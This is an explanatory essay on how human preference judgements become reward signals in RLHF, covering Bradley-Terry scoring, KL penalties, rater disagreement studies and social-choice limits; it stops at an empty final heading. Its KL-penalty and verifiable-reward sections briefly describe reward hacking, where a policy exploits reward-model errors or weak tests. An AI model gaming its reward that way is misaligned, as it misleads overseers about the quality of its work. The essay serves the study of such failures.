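# Rewarding the quality of generated text when quality is subjective and depends on context

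## How a judgement about text becomes a training signal

A language model is a program that takes in text, assigns probabilities to what might come next, and writes by drawing from those probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing writing. This makes it fluent, but a likely continuation of a request is not always a good answer to it. So developers train the model again on judgements of its own answers. They give each answer a number, called the reward, and adjust the model so that answers with high rewards become more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible answer some probability.

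A program can calculate the reward for a sum or a piece of code, but nobody knows how to write such a program for most writing. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers cannot state what people want from a model's answers as a precise formula to optimise, so they use records of people's preferences as a proxy. The usual way to turn those records into a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

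### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a user types this request, or prompt: "Write a short note to a friend whose father has died. He was very funny and always beat me at cards." Developers have the model write two answers. Note A reads: "I'm so sorry about your dad. He was the funniest man I knew, and he never once let me win at cards. Call me any time." Note B reads: "Please accept my deepest condolences on the loss of your father. My thoughts are with you and your family."

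A paid rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the pick together make a preference pair. Developers collect many thousands of these pairs and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. Developers then train the policy, the model that writes the answers. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

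Raters compare answers because comparing is easier than writing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that tone, politeness, creativity and harmlessness are hard to capture in a single "correct" response. Few people could write the ideal condolence note, for example, but most could choose between two drafts.

The best-known early use of the method on a general assistant was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, which gave a reasonable starting policy. For the reward model, the team used 33,000 prompts and had the contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. This gathered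 comparisons quickly, since ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, since every score came from the reward model. Raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's, even when the trained model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

In that last stage, human judgements can affect the policy only through the fitted score, so anything the raters considered that the score does not capture has no effect. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the pairs, but their data also records only which answer the raters preferred.

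### What the score means

To get from picks to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each answer a score, r(A) and r(B), and supposes that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the gap between them, d = r(A) − r(B):

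P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives an even chance, and a large positive gap brings the chance close to 1. Solving for the gap gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. If 70% of raters prefer note A, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. At 90%, it is about 2.2.

The reward model is trained on single verdicts, A or B, not on the 70% figure. The loss for each verdict is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the rater's pick. With a gap of 0.85, a verdict for A has a loss of 0.36 and a verdict for B has a loss of 1.20. Over seven verdicts for A and three for B, the average is 0.61. The average would be 0.69 if the model scored the notes equally, and 0.73 if it put A ahead by 2, because the loss on the three verdicts for B would be much larger. The average loss is lowest when the gap reproduces the raters'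 split.

Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 100.85 and 100, so a high score does not by itself show that an answer is good. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

### The KL penalty

A reward model is an estimate from limited data, and it is most reliable on answers like those that the raters compared. A policy that chases its score without restraint can wander into text where the estimate is wrong, and collect reward for features that the score favours and readers do not (reward hacking). The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each answer the training uses this quantity in place of the bare score:

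reward = r(answer) − β × ln(probability under the policy now / probability under the starting policy)

The constant β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for changing. Suppose training has made each token in a 100-token answer 10% more probable than it was. The whole answer is then 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, times as probable as before. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 9.5, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.95, which is more than the 0.85 by which note A beat note B. Small changes to each token quickly add up to a large penalty, so the policy should make them only where they raise the score by more than the penalty.

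*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it rewards variety, which discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. Variety also matters in itself for condolence notes, because a policy that sent every mourner the same well-liked paragraph would be doing badly even if it scored well.

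### Answers that a program can check

Developers can do without raters when a definite check exists. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this works for mathematics, code with unit tests (small programs that run the code and check its results), formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. A policy can still exploit weak tests, but the check does not depend on anyone's taste. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), lists this removal of subjectivity among the method's main advantages.

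An experiment on coding tasks suggests that running tests can be a better way to select training exercises than asking a language model, even when the language model has the correct answer. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) filtered out faulty or badly pitched programming exercises before training a small model on the rest. In one version they ran candidate solutions against tests, and in another they asked a language model to compare the solutions with the known answer. Before this training, the small model solved 36.8% of a set of competition problems. Its score rose to 42.8% after training on the exercises selected with tests, but fell to 28.0% after training on those selected by the language model.

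The condolence note has no single correct answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes the true objective in creative writing or summarising as a hidden quality function, which no available program computes. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) says that an open-ended request can have many valid answers, and that an answer can meet one part of the request and miss another. A pass-or-fail test can't record which parts an answer met.

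*From RLVR to RLSVR* tries to get round the problem by turning writing or summarising into a game in which one player is secretly a spy and the players vote on whom they suspect. The software that runs the game has a record of who the spy is, so it can compute the rewards by rule, with no rater and no reward model. However, this verifies only the outcome of the game. Finding out whether players who do well at it also write better summaries still requires judging the summaries.

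### History: from word overlap to learned scores

Researchers used to score prose with programs. For years the standard measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. It was easy to run and repeatable. The two notes show its weakness. If B is the reference, A scores close to zero because they share only the words "the", "your" and "and". A copy of B with "father" changed to "cat" would get a nearly perfect score.

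Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. For pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated human examples, ROUGE picked the same winner as the raters about 57% of the time. For summaries from models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while their learned reward model still agreed with the raters 62% of the time. ROUGE therefore stopped tracking the raters' preferences as the summaries improved, which is when a training signal has to detect finer differences. When they used each measure to choose the best of many candidate summaries, quality stopped improving sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level, than with the reward model.

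Training with the learned reward also produced better summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Part of this advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, but most of the preference remained after the team corrected for length.

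### Noise, subjectivity and context

The raters in these projects were carefully chosen and trained, but they still disagreed. Two of the InstructGPT contractors gave the same verdict on a pair of responses 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted the verdicts of the contractors it had learned from 72.4% of the time, so it did about as well as another contractor would have. Liu and colleagues call human feedback "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous". These words name different things, as note A illustrates.

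A judgement is noisy when the same rater judges the same pair inconsistently. A rater might compare two condolence notes on Monday and pick A, then see them again on Thursday, tired and forty comparisons into a shift, and pick B, even though neither the notes nor the rater's views on condolence have changed. Collecting more verdicts from the same person would average out this noise.

A judgement about text is subjective when it depends on who is judging. One reader finds the joke about cards the warmest thing in the condolence letter, because it shows that the writer knew the man. Another thinks that jokes have no place in such a letter. Asking them again would not resolve the disagreement, because each would give the same answer.

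The same judge, with the same taste, can judge the same text differently in different contexts. A reader who loves a joke in a condolence card between old friends would be appalled to find it in a letter from the hospital where the father died. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues note that a shorter or longer summary may be better depending on how the reader wants to trade brevity against coverage. Raters often have to guess what the reader wants. The InstructGPT contractors judged responses to prompts they had not written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could have misunderstood what users intended.

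The same preference data can arise in three ways. Suppose 70% of verdicts favour note A over note B. Every rater may be torn and pick A seven times in ten. Seven raters in ten may always pick A while the rest always pick B. Or all the raters may agree that A suits a friend and B suits an institution, but seven in ten happened to picture a friend. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 0.85 in each case. Asking the same rater twice separates torn raters from divided ones, because a torn rater repeats a verdict 58% of the time and a firm one always does. Comparing different raters doesn't, because two raters drawn at random would agree 58% of the time in both cases (0.7² + 0.3²). Detecting the effect of context requires stating the situation and asking again. An ordinary preference pair records neither a second verdict nor a situation, which matters because much of the disagreement between raters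 turns out not to be error.

### Offensive and harmful text

Whether a text is offensive or dangerous is also a judgement of quality, and it becomes a training signal in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to consider biased, toxic or otherwise harmful content when ranking answers, so each ranking combined judgements of harm with other judgements of quality. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict when a user asks for something harmful. The team prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but asked the contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from different priorities than those used to judge the finished system. Companies still collect both kinds of judgement from people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, the company uses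 crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Harm depends on context at least as much as tact does. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of toxic text, which could do damage if it came from a public chatbot but might be useful to someone training a program to detect toxicity. Early in the project they asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They instead asked narrower questions about whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

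A contractor can answer most of those questions from the text alone, which makes the labels easier to collect but leaves them incomplete. Note B contains nothing sexual, violent or denigrating, and any customer assistant could send it, but it is a threat if someone posts it anonymously to a person whose father is alive.

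## Why readers disagree about the same answer

Most published preference datasets include only the majority's choice or the average of several raters' judgments for each pair of answers, so a vote of three to one can look the same as a vote of four to none. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual judgments behind two such datasets, with help from their creators, and studied the pairs on which raters disagreed.

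### What raters disagree about

The first dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters from a pool of 189. Raters either picked the better answer and marked it as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. The second, HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters, from a pool of roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States, scored each answer's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

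Researchers called a pair of answers diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one preference was more than slight. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 met this definition. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The InstructGPT contractors' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, if chance agreement was 50%. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted version, which penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones, and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These figures are ordinary for general chatbot requests.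 In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters judged each turn of a conversation. Their mean kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about 25% of items.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why readers disagreed, and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
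|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
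| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Another user's request could reasonably be read in two ways. Asked to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one model described itself as a server, while the other displayed a server's command prompt and waited for input.

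Readers disagree about some answers because their tastes differ, and about others because they assume different contexts. Taste explains why they disagree over two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". When they compare two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one of which assumes some knowledge of quantum mechanics, they disagree because they picture different users, and they might agree if they knew who was asking. Disagreement about length could have either cause, since a reader may dislike long answers in general or may have imagined someone in a hurry.

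Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreement therefore reflects raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. However, the researchers inferred these causes from reading the pairs. When three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Almost any two answers also differ in length, so a difference in length does not prove that length decided the vote.

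### Experts

Specialists might be expected to agree more than crowdworkers. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine of them: three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years' experience. The experts used six dimensions, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size, to score business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores and tested it on 438 proposals, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

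With no information about the expert, the model matched one person's scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. This suggests that the experts scored differently, but it compares them with a model rather than with one another. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected a larger dataset that allows a direct comparison, with 3,109 expert scores on 307 proposals of the same kind. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but works for any number of raters. Among the language-technology experts, alpha ranged from 0.48 for market size down to −0.23, worse than chance, for whether customers need the product.

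Part of this disagreement comes from how experts use the scale. Some marked more strictly than others, and two experts who rank the proposals identically can still give them different scores. So Hirota and colleagues checked whether experts placed the same proposals in their own top halves, and report more agreement on this looser test. They divided the number of proposals in both experts' top halves by the number in either. But this measure has a different baseline, because two experts who each picked half of the proposals at random would score about 0.33, not 0. A higher number therefore does not by itself mean more agreement.

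A language model usually predicted an expert's new scores better when it was given that expert's own earlier scores than when it was given other experts' scores. The earlier scores would not have helped if the experts had scored carelessly. Strictness probably accounts for some of the improvement, since a model can learn that an expert tends to give low scores without learning what the expert values.

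Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. They edited a model's internal parameters using either the expert's professional background alone or the background and the stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, and raised it for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is tacit, meaning that experts cannot fully put it into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the experts may have been rationalising their scores. The small model and the editing method, which was designed for facts, may also have made poor use of the extra text.

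The accuracy figures need similar caution. The model matched the experts' scores 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to innovativeness being more subjective. Yet Hirota and colleagues describe innovativeness as a five-point scale, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 4% result suggests that the model's scores were in the wrong part of the scale. In fact, the language-technology experts agreed more about innovativeness (an alpha of 0.33) than about technical validity (−0.03).

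About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores this covers, but all three shares are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. The result is a reason to run a larger test, but not a reliable estimate of how much experts' scores change over time.

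### From business proposals to prose

Lin and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise to other tasks, and the numbers probably would not. Judging a proposal depends on facts outside the text, such as who else sells the product, and experts may disagree because they know different things. Readers of a short piece of prose mostly have the same evidence. The point about tacit criteria seems more likely to apply here. A reader who likes the joke about cards in note A, for example, may find it hard to say what makes a joke suitable for a condolence note.

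Readers trained in writing can share a standard for good prose that most other readers don't hold. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), people compared pairs of short passages in the style of well-known authors, one by a professional-level writer and one by an AI model. On which passage was better written, the 28 readers with training from leading US writing programmes had a kappa of 0.41, while the 516 college-educated general readers had a kappa of 0.08. When the AI passages came from ordinary prompting, the trained readers strongly favoured the human passages and the general readers leaned towards the AI ones. A reward fitted to either group's verdicts would push a model away from what the other group liked.

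*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar divide in data from 101 readers of 1,471 stories. One group, mostly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story developed its themes and varied its rhetoric.

Training does not guarantee agreement, though. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) selected seven English and psychology students from 70 applicants, trained them, and paid each $100 to compare 60 pairs of short stories. Their average alpha was 0.07, and two students gave the same verdict 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Strong AI models had written both stories in every pair, so the differences in quality were small. An earlier study asked the same questions about a mixture of stories by people and by weaker models, and its readers' average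 ratings were much more reliable. Agreement therefore depends on the texts as well as the readers, and it may fall as models improve and the answers in each pair become more alike.

The researchers argue that the students disagreed because they valued different things. Their evidence includes three pairs with a clear difference in quality, on which the students were unanimous. This is weak support, because seven people choosing at random would be unanimous on about one pair in 64. The students' individual choices are stronger evidence. Each pair contained one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. One student chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7% of the time. Someone choosing at random in 60 pairs would nearly always pick it between 37% and 63% of the time, so at least the first student had a definite preference.

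Criteria for prose can shift too. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers began to question their own ideas of good writing after learning that they had preferred an AI's text to a human's. Lin and colleagues' experts, by contrast, changed their scores without any such disclosure.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Raters can also agree because they have all missed the same thing. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and compared the results with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with higher ratings for overall quality, at 0.68. In the study's attention checks, which paired a normal answer with one written for a different prompt,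 the raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so inattention alone doesn't explain the missed errors.

The models in that experiment are now obsolete, and its design did not separate tone from content. Telling a model to be cautious also made its answers shorter and reduced the errors in them. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated the tone by swapping only words such as "perhaps" and "definitely". They showed each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture was morally acceptable, and planted errors in many of the explanations. A confident tone cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about two fifths. It made almost no difference to how far readers agreed with the AI's conclusion or trusted it. This supports the 2023 finding that confident wording makes errors harder to notice, but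 gives no sign that it persuades people more.

The kind of error mattered even more than the tone. Readers flagged 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out a necessary step. They also flagged 15.5% of explanations with no planted error. A rater comparing two answers would probably also have trouble noticing what an answer leaves out, and if two raters both miss an omission, their ratings will show confident agreement.

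Raters' reading habits add to the problem. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded these habits in *Tracing How Annotators Think* by blurring the text on the screen so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers. They rarely skipped the start of an answer but often skipped the end, especially in the answer they rejected. In 54% of trials they reread something, most often the answer they chose. Raters thus seem to form an opinion partway through and then check the answer they prefer. If a condolence note had a bad last line, several raters could approve the note without having read that line.

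### Carelessness, instructions and pay

Many developers blame disagreement on careless labelling, which they think clearer instructions and better pay would fix. There is evidence for this view. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites work in which people contradicted their own earlier labels about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Other causes it lists are unclear guidelines, fatigue, and raters who choose whatever labels earn money fastest.

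A person's preference between two chatbot answers can change within days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. They were judging answers to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what the user wanted.

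Inconsistency on this scale could produce a great deal of disagreement by itself. Suppose that all raters have exactly the same taste, but each gives a verdict against it one time in five. A rater would then repeat a verdict 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), as in the retest. Four such raters would be unanimous on only 41% of pairs (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) and split on the other 59%. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref. The comparison is rough, because the retest was small and their definition of divergence leaves out splits where every preference was slight. Still, frequent splits alone do not show that raters want different things. The evidence for real differences comes from people who lean the same way over many judgements, like the student who chose one kind of story 80% of the time.

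Raters can be inconsistent even when they read carefully. De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds a word against 315), covered about the same share of the text, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. If carelessness caused most disagreements, these raters should have read faster or skipped more. They seem to have struggled because the answers were close, which higher pay would not change.

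Better instructions and pay would probably help most with errors. Factual mistakes and broken output contributed to 14% of the diverging pairs from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, and a rater with the time and knowledge to check facts would catch more of them. Hosking and colleagues likewise suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate. Clear rules about ties could also help. In 63% of the disagreements in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), one rater called a tie and the other chose a side. When both raters chose a side, their mean kappa was 0.68, though this is slightly inflated because the researchers had dropped the rater who agreed least with the others.

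Instructions can also hide disagreement that still exists among users. If a developer tells every rater to prefer the shorter answer, raters will stop disagreeing about the 356-word reply about necklaces, but users will still differ over how much they want to read. None of these studies varied the pay or the instructions while keeping the same pairs, so we can't tell from them how much disagreement would remain if either changed.

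Some developers discard the disputed pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most. This removes some mistakes, but it also removes prompts like the one about the PostgreSQL server, where the raters disagreed because both answers were reasonable.

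## How one score combines conflicting judgements

A developer who keeps the disputed pairs has to combine the raters' conflicting judgements into one score per answer. Some raters' views then count for more than others'. In standard RLHF, this weighting results from the calculation used to fit the reward model, without anyone choosing it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how a single score combines conflicting judgements. They define hidden context as anything that affected a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the clearest example, because developers usually pool judgements anonymously. The rater's mood also counts, as do the rater's instructions if developers merge data collected under different instructions.

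### Ranking by average win rate

When raters compare a prompt's possible answers two at a time, an answer's Borda count is its chance of winning, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry score fitted to comparisons from raters with different hidden contexts ranks the answers by Borda count.

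The proof rests on one condition. The loss is lowest when, for every answer a,

sum over all answers c of logistic(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over all answers c of P(a preferred to c)

The right side adds up the answer's actual win rates, and the left side adds up the win rates that the scores predict. Raising r(a) always raises the left side, so an answer with a higher actual total must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and complete freedom to set each score. A real reward model is a neural network trained on limited data, so its scores follow the Borda order only roughly.

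This rule is often harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, the Borda order matches the order of average value. The two orders can differ when some answers divide readers more than others.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader and three lengths of summary:

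| Value to each type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If each reader chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either rival, so it gets the highest score despite having the lowest average value. This lead is so small that it would hardly change a policy trained with a KL penalty. But the scores also wouldn't move the policy towards the summaries that two thirds of readers feel strongly about.

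An answer's average win rate depends on its rivals, so the fitted order also depends on which answers the developers sampled. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first, even with unlimited comparisons. They found similar reversals when they estimated values from a survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car. The option with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of every political group.

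Raters, like voters under the Borda rule, can gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants answer A to score highest, and sees B as its main rival, can rank B below an answer that is plainly worse.

According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), earlier work found that when a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF follows the majority's preference on each pair and ranks first any answer that a majority prefers to every other answer. This partly defends RLHF, but only if the majority's choice is the one that does readers the most good.

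### How strongly readers feel

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. For the rest, the information may determine whether they can afford college.

Suppose answer A mentions the grant and answer B uses the space for something else. 80% of readers value B at 1.0 and A at 0.9, while the other 20% value A at 1.0 and B at 0. The average value is 0.92 for A (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.0) and 0.80 for B. But if readers always pick the answer they value more, B wins 80% of the time, and its fitted score is higher than A's by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4.

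A better method of fitting the same data would not solve this. Imagine a second population in which 80% of readers value B at 1.0 and A at 0, while 20% value A at 1.0 and B at 0.9. The comparisons again come out 80 to 20 for B, but now B is better on average, by 0.98 to 0.20. A developer who sees only the comparisons can't tell which population produced them, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that any method that learns scores from such comparisons alone will, for some population, rank options in a different order than their average value would.

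Real readers do make errors, which can help. Suppose that each reader prefers B with probability logistic(k × the difference in value), where a larger k means more reliable choices. The first population then behaves as follows:

| k | Well-off readers who pick B | Low-income readers who pick B | All readers who pick B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 12% | 46% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | under 0.1% | 58% |
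| No errors | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At k = 2, well-off readers split almost evenly because they are nearly indifferent, while low-income readers pick A seven times in eight because they feel more strongly, so A wins overall. At k = 10, the well-off readers choose more reliably, and their mild preference outweighs the other group's need. More accurate raters' choices therefore show more clearly which answer each person prefers, but less clearly how much they prefer it.

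Errors give information about how strongly readers feel only if they become less frequent as feelings grow stronger. If every reader picked the wrong answer one time in five, however strongly they felt, B would still win 68% of comparisons. The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that errors do become less frequent to some extent, since people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.

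Comparisons also stop showing how strong a preference is once a person picks the same answer almost every time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users value an answer at 1, the rest value it at −M, and everyone values the alternative at 0. When M is 4, the answer's average value is −0.5, but it wins about 52% of comparisons and so gets the higher score, as it would even if M were a million.

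Aouad and colleagues also showed that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, users with firmer preferences count less in the fit. Each user's values are weighted by the average of p(1 − p), where p is that user's chance of picking one answer over the other. The weight is 0.25 for someone who is equally likely to pick either answer in every pair, and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same way 99 times in 100.

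### How much value training can lose

In the college example, a policy that always gives B provides an average value of 0.80. The best possible average is 0.92, which is 1.15 times as high. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how large this ratio could become. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. They assume that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that readers choose by the noisy rule above.

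Some loss is unavoidable. If each reader supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.3 at k = 2 and 5 at k = 10. To see where the 5 comes from, suppose that 4.8% of readers value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With k at 10, these groups balance so that every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer is worth five times as much on average as any other, but nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it from the rest.

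A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It treats training as a game between two policies, without scoring individual answers. A policy wins a round if readers prefer its answer, and the solution is a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. If readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a policy that always gave the same answer would lose to one that always gave another, so the solution varies its answers. The solution at least draws with every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average value, so its own average value cannot be much lower.

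RLHF has a weaker guarantee than Nash learning. If the policy can move any distance from the starting model, RLHF's worst case grows at least in proportion to k, about twice as fast as Nash learning's. If a KL limit holds the policy near the starting model, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with k, and it is unbounded for some ways of choosing which answers to pair.

The exponential case arises because an answer's score depends on which answers it is usually compared with. Suppose that raters nearly always compare answers a and b with a third answer, c. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but a tiny minority values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b gets a higher score than a because the minority makes it lose slightly less often. This matters only if the policy cannot give c, because the starting model almost never writes it and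 the KL limit prevents the policy from learning to. Training then pushes the policy towards b. At k = 10, a minority of two raters in 10,000 is enough to cause this, even though the average value of a is then 500 times that of b.

These bounds describe worst cases with unusual populations. In the last example, c has to appear in the training data about 22,000 times as often as a or b, while the starting model hardly ever produces it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the exponential result for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. The phrase "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle means that RLHF does reasonably well at raising average value. The paper's analysis centres on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the starting model produces. Developers can reduce that mismatch by having raters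 compare the starting model's own answers.

Losses on real preferences seem to be far smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the results against held-back ratings. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28 on average. A method that was given each person's group memberships, and could serve different coffees to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. Coffee is a gentle test because the stakes are low.

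Nash learning would not help the low-income students either. With only two answers, it picks the one the majority prefers, as RLHF does, so it would choose B whenever k is above about 5.

### Asking raters for more than a pick

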